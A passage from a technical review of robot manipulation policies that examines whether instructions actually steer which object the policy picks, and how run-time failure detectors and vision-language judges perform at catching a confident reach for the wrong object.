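The marking examples came from LIBERO-CF's own scenes and instructions, so these results don't measure how well the models handle unfamiliar requests. When Ji and colleagues left whole scenes out of the marking, OpenWAM completed 49.6% of the new tasks in those scenes, and InternW0-Δ completed 67.7%. On a real robot whose demonstrations only showed it pressing a red button, OpenWAM pressed the requested green or blue button in all 10 trials, compared with none before.

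Better marking can make execution worse. In one set of placing tasks, the share of episodes with a valid grasp by LingBot-VA fell from 95.2% to 64.4%.

The decomposition offers an explanation of why the method works. A classifier with weights w that is right under both instructions needs w · (U + I) > 0 and w · (U − I) < 0, which together mean

w · I > |w · U|

Training can do this by enlarging I. On scenes without marks, the average I at the intervention layer grew in length from 3.4 to 14.1, while the average U shrank from 26.1 to 22.9. The direction of I changed little at that layer (a cosine of 0.90, where 1 means identical), so training seems to have amplified a signal that was already there. The direction changed more in later layers.

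### No influence, or too little

The two-number example and the A-and-B example explain the same failure differently and lead to different predictions. If the later layers don't use the instruction signal at all, amplifying it will have no effect, and only changing those layers can help. If they do use it but a competing signal outweighs it, amplifying the instruction signal or weakening the competing one should change the choice. In that case, the instruction should also slightly affect the arm's movement even when the arm still goes to the wrong object.

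Ji and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that encoded targets don't contribute to behaviour. Jiang and colleagues actually make a milder claim, that the target rarely determines the choice, and some of their evidence fits a competition between the old and new targets. Changing the instruction altered the movements that all four of their models were preparing, even though the robots mostly kept to the old target. Competition would also fit an earlier result on LIBERO-CF, where removing the old target from the scene made the policies touch the new one much more often.

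Some policies, though, may have almost nothing to amplify. In ManipScope, changing the colour word did not measurably change the first movement of Motus or two other policies. Ji and colleagues also tested Motus, on 87 sets of instructions that differed by one word, and found that its movements differed reliably in only six.

In those six, copying activations between runs showed that the effect entered mainly through the image tokens in layers 1 to 10. Layers 24 to 28 had the most attention on the instruction but almost no effect, which is another reason not to infer influence from attention.

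In most of the other ManipScope policies, the colour word did change the first movement, but not towards the named block. Anyone measuring an intervention has to be able to recognise such misdirected effects too. Ji and colleagues' measure for Motus does so by comparing the altered movement x with the movement x_R of the run that receives the activations and the movement x_D of the run that donates them:

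λ = (x − x_R) · (x_D − x_R) / ‖x_D − x_R‖²

A λ of 0 means no progress towards the donor's movement, and 1 means the full distance. Suppose the receiving run moves the gripper 10 cm left and the donor run moves it 10 cm right. If the altered run moves it 10 cm left and 8 cm up, λ is 0 even though the action has changed.

Li and colleagues replaced internal representations in Motus with those from a run under a different instruction. They then measured how much the predicted actions changed and whether preference shifted towards the other run's goal. The actions changed, but the results did not establish a shift towards that goal. The researchers did not execute the altered actions.

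By contrast, copying the image-token activations gave a λ of almost exactly 1 in Ji and colleagues' six sets, which they had selected because the instruction already made a difference. In ManipScope, Motus rarely touched the right block under both instructions. A donor run may therefore often have been heading for the wrong block too, in which case copying its activations could hardly supply the right goal.

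### What internal readings can and can't add

A behavioural test can establish that a policy went for the wrong object. Internal readings can help locate the fault, and different faults need different repairs. If the object's name is lost early on, the language processing needs repair. If the name is retained but the image patches don't reflect it, marking the target during training is a promising fix and takes less work than recording new demonstrations. If the patches reflect it and the arm still goes elsewhere, the fault is likely in the later layers.

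These methods require access to the model's weights, or at least its activations, which outside evaluators of a commercial robot may not get. The strongest interventions also require object outlines and paired runs from identical starting states, which are easy to obtain in a simulator but laborious to produce with a physical robot.

The findings may not hold for other model designs. Ji and colleagues' decomposition covers only one OpenWAM checkpoint, and the same injection method controlled π0.5 almost completely but redirected SmolVLA only about half the time.

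Probes cannot yet replace rollouts. Ji and colleagues checked whether OpenWAM succeeded more often on the instructions where their patch probe was more accurate. Within each version of the model, the rank correlation was only about 0.3, which is not distinguishable from zero with 15 scenes.

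## Detecting a wrong choice while the robot is running

The tests in the earlier sections take place before a robot is deployed, so they don't help a person who asks for the white bowl and sees the arm reach for the black one. A *run-time detector* monitors a rollout as it happens and raises an alarm if the robot seems likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. Most detectors are meant to predict failures of every kind, and few studies have tested whether they detect a smooth, confident reach for the wrong object in a familiar scene.

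### From a score to an alarm

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives a general definition of a detector. At time t, the detector receives the observations and actions so far and outputs a score s_t, which should be higher when the run looks less like a successful one. It raises an alarm the first time s_t exceeds a threshold. Some detectors also receive the policy's internal activations, its next action chunk or the instruction.

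*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold using successful runs alone. Suppose an engineer records the highest score in each of nine successful runs:

0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.41, 0.46

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds 0.46 is therefore 1 in 10, and a threshold of 0.46 limits false alarms to 10% of successful runs, averaged over possible sets of calibration runs. With n runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the highest scores, where

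k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A limit of 5% needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer than that k is larger than n.

Scores often rise during difficult parts of a task, such as a grasp, even when all is well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, therefore let the threshold vary over time:

δ_t = μ_t + qσ_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and spread of the successful runs' scores at time t. The engineer calibrates q much as before, using each run's largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t. If q is 2.4, the threshold is 0.32 when the mean is 0.20 and the spread is 0.05, and 0.64 when the mean is 0.40 and the spread is 0.10.

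Calibration of this kind limits only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet the limit perfectly.

### Unfamiliar scenes and uncertain movements

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain. FIPER needs no examples of failure.

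FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two small networks that take the policy's internal summary of the camera images as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. Their outputs differ more on images unlike those from the successful runs, so FIPER uses the distance between the outputs as a score.

The policy generates a batch of possible action chunks from the same observation. For each future step, the software sorts the predicted positions into bins and estimates their entropy as a measure of uncertainty. If half of the chunks head for a bowl far to the left and half for a bowl far to the right, the variance is large, but the positions fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the positions were scattered evenly over 16 bins in the middle, the variance would be smaller, but the entropy would be 4 bits. Römer and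 colleagues want only the scattered case to count as uncertain, because a good policy may have several valid options, such as which object to pick up first.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including stacking blocks in simulation and folding a rope into a pretzel shape with a real arm. They caused failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the rope's starting position. They calibrated it on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one.

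| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, separate threshold for each moment | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, threshold calibrated over whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, threshold calibrated over whole runs | 98% | 82% | 8% |

FIPER's main result comes from the first rule, which reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.) The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this rule, because each moment of a run gives another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee does cover the second rule, but its false-alarm rate of 16% is well above the 1% to 10% it was calibrated for, probably because the test included successful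 runs in altered scenes and the calibration didn't.

FIPER would probably miss a confident reach for the wrong bowl. In a familiar scene, its score for unfamiliar observations is low. If the policy has a strong habit of reaching for that bowl, nearly all of its sampled movements go there, so the score for disagreement among them is low too. This prediction is an inference, since Römer and colleagues tested only policies trained on a single task, with no instructions to follow. Such habits are common in policies that do take instructions. In ManipScope, Li and colleagues found that policies went for the same object whatever the instruction in 68% of starting states. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes how a detector that measures how far a policy's internal features are from its fine-tuning data can similarly miss failures whose features stay close to that data.

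### Predicting whether the run will succeed

A detector can also learn from past runs what success and failure look like. Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023), in *Asking for Help*, added a second output to a behaviour-cloning policy that opened latched doors. They trained this output to predict the final result, +1 for success and −1 for failure, with values closer to zero early in the run. When the robot's elbow was about to hit the door frame, for example, the prediction fell below −0.3, and the robot stopped and asked for help. The method caught 81% of failures and asked for help unnecessarily in 14% of successful runs.

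*Foresight* makes its predictions with a world model instead of the policy's own features. At each decision, the world model takes recent images and the policy's next action chunk and predicts features of the images that should follow. A second network takes the sequence of predictions so far and outputs a failure score. Its training data have only one label per run, success or failure, so every moment of a failed run counts as an example of failure, even if the mistake came near the end.

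| Test | Typical successful run | Foresight, balanced accuracy | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 94% | 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 80% | 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 78% | 64% |

These figures come from the tolerated false-alarm rate that gave the best balanced accuracy, which was 2% on the first two benchmarks and 20% on BEHAVIOR-1K. The results combine all types of failure. The examples that Zhang, Lu and colleagues illustrate are all execution failures (a dropped book, missed grasps and a failed attempt to stack a cube).

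Foresight's detector receives images and actions but no instruction, so it cannot detect a wrong choice when the instruction alone determines which object is right. If a robot picks up the black bowl in exactly the same way twice, the detector gives both attempts the same score, even if one of the instructions asked for the white bowl. In a scene where the task never changes, the detector could still learn that taking a certain object usually ends in failure.

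Including the instruction might not be enough to detect a wrong choice. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict success from the internal features of several VLAs. The target was 0 throughout a failed run and 0.99 raised to the number of remaining steps in a successful one, or about 0.61 with 50 steps to go. They compared moments from the same task and the same step so that the probe could not rely on the task or the time elapsed. Probes on π0.5 gave the higher score to the moment with the higher target about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

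Most of this signal seems to come from what the scene looks like. On tasks left out of training, features from DINOv2, a general image network that takes no text input, predicted the target nearly as well as the VLAs' features (51% of the variance explained, against 55%). Zhang, Nie and colleagues also swapped the instruction while keeping the images fixed. The original instruction received the higher score in only 53.7% of pairs, and with a different layer or random seed the swapped instruction scored slightly higher on average. A probe like this may detect that a task is going well but not that it is the wrong task.

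### Good separation, frequent warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) showed that a detector can be a nuisance in use even when it separates dangerous moments from safe ones very well in recorded runs. Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success from 57 to 17 runs in 100, and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. In the failed runs, the probe ranked a step from the last 15 before the failure above another step 97% of the time.

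With the rectangle removed, the same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run. Some were probably justified, given that OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such runs. Still, a supervisor would be interrupted more than three times per task on average.

The threshold explains much of this. Mahato and Ren set it so that 5% of the *steps* in the unobstructed runs would exceed it. A 400-step run would have 20 such steps on average, enough for several separate warnings. Conformal calibration on each run's highest score limits the share of *runs* with any alarm, but the higher threshold will usually miss more failures. Even the 97% is optimistic, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the camera image shifted about instead, the figure fell to 69%.

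False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as policies improve. The door-opening policy succeeded about 85% of the time, so at Gokmen and colleagues' error rates, about half of the robot's requests for help would be unnecessary. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) compares detectors at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. In one of its tests, the policy succeeded in 1,878 episodes and failed in 58. That means about 182 false alarms, so even if a detector caught every failure, about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

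*Lead time*, the interval between the alarm and the failure, can also be misleading, because a detector that sounded from the first step would have the longest lead time possible. In one test with the rectangle in place, Mahato and Ren's probe had a lead time of 182 steps, but it also gave ten warnings per run. Römer and colleagues allow for this by combining speed and accuracy in one measure. A caught failure scores 1 − d, where d is the fraction of the time limit that had passed when the alarm sounded, and flagging a successful run lowers the detector's score. FIPER averaged 0.65 on this measure, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method.

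An alarm is useful only if the response to it helps, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates detectors together with the interventions they trigger. This matters for wrong choices because a policy prompted to try again may reach for the same wrong object. Mahato and Ren grouped wrong-object grasps with drops and stalls, so their data don't show how often their probe would detect a reach for the wrong object.

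### Asking whether the motion matches the instruction

A vision-language model can watch the robot and judge whether it is doing what the instruction says. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested this on failures where the robot competently completes the wrong task. They took successful demonstrations and paired half of them with the instruction for a similar task, such as "lift the blue block" for a recording of the robot lifting the red one. A judge can detect these failures only by comparing the movement with the instruction.

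The paper's own judge, also called I-FailSense, is a fine-tuned vision-language model with extra classifiers attached to several layers. The error rates below follow from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall. A missed mismatch is a wrong task that the judge accepted, and a false alarm is a correct task that it rejected.

| Judge | Simulation: missed mismatches | Simulation: false alarms | Real robots: missed mismatches | Real robots: false alarms |
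|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 75% | 5% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 8% | 9% | 40% |
| I-FailSense | 13% | 6% | 21% | 30% |

GPT-4o caught nearly every mismatch, but only because it also rejected most of the correct runs. I-FailSense did well in simulation, which shows that a judge can catch a robot competently performing the wrong task. On real recordings, however, it rejected 30% of correct runs, even after training on such recordings. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are old models, and current ones would probably do better. The GPT-6 agent in ManipScope nearly always chose the right object, but choosing an object is a different task from judging a video.

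In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report wrong-object failures separately from other failures. They trained a vision-language model, also called Guardian, on more than 36,000 examples of successes and failures. They created some of the failures by having a simulated robot handle the wrong object. The model caught 85% of wrong-object failures in execution, with a false-positive rate of 9%.

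Guardian compares images from before and after each step of a task, and I-FailSense uses a few frames spread over the whole run, so both judges can detect a wrong choice only after the robot has acted on it. If the robot has moved the wrong bowl, it can still put it back, but late detection is little use if it has already poured a drink into that bowl. With a world action model, a judge could examine the predicted video instead. In ManipScope, Motus's predicted videos showed which block the gripper would touch before it got there, even when it was the wrong block. A judge that could reliably identify the block might have stopped those runs before contact, but nobody has tested this.

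*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checks the policy against the instruction without a separate judge of the motion. It estimates which parts of the image most influence the policy's next action, then calculates how much of that influence comes from the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the remaining objects and the gripper. It compares how these four shares change over time with how they change in a successful run, using dynamic time warping to allow for differences in speed. If the shares stay too far from the expected pattern for three seconds, the robot stops.

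The detector was tested on four VLAs with reworded versions of LIBERO's Goal tasks. It stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones, typically stopping the failed runs 5 to 12 seconds into the 20 seconds allowed. When a robot reaches for the wrong bowl, the policy's attention should shift from the named object to a competitor, so this design has a better chance of catching the error than FIPER or Foresight. However, the published rates combine all failures, so they don't show how often the detector catches reaches for the wrong object. It would miss such a reach if the policy's attention stayed on the named object while the arm went elsewhere.

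Wrong choices were common among these policies. Darwish and colleagues also combined familiar actions and objects into 24 new, feasible instructions, and none of the four VLAs completed any of them. In 17 of the 24 runs, OpenVLA did a task from its training data instead.

### When calibration makes the wrong choice look normal

Suppose an engineer calibrates a detector in the kitchen where every instruction asks for the black bowl. The policy ignores the instruction and always takes the black bowl, so the engineer has plenty of successful runs to calibrate on and sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. Then somebody asks for the white bowl, and the robot takes the black one as smoothly as it did in those runs.

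If neither the policy nor the detector uses the instruction, these wrong runs have the same images, actions and scores as the successful runs used for calibration. The guarantee then applies to them too:

P(alarm | neatly executed wrong choice) ≤ 5%

The rule that prevents false alarms on successful runs also causes the wrong choice to go undetected. Recording more successful runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same threshold.

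The calculation covers an extreme case. If the new instruction unsettles the policy a little, the scores may rise, and some detectors would pick up the change. The calculation also doesn't apply to a judge that compares the movement with the instruction. But a detector that merely receives the instruction as input could learn to ignore it for the same reason the policy did, if each scene in its training data had only one task.

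An engineer can use recordings of successful runs to test whether a detector checks which object the person asked for, without running the robot again. The engineer replaces each recorded instruction with one for another object in the scene and recalculates the scores. If the detector reads the policy's activations, the policy has to process the recorded images again with the new instruction. If the scores barely change, the detector is not checking which object the person asked for. A detector that passes still needs a test on rollouts from target reassignment, in which the engineer reports the share of wrong choices caught and the time of each alarm separately from the results for drops and missed grasps.
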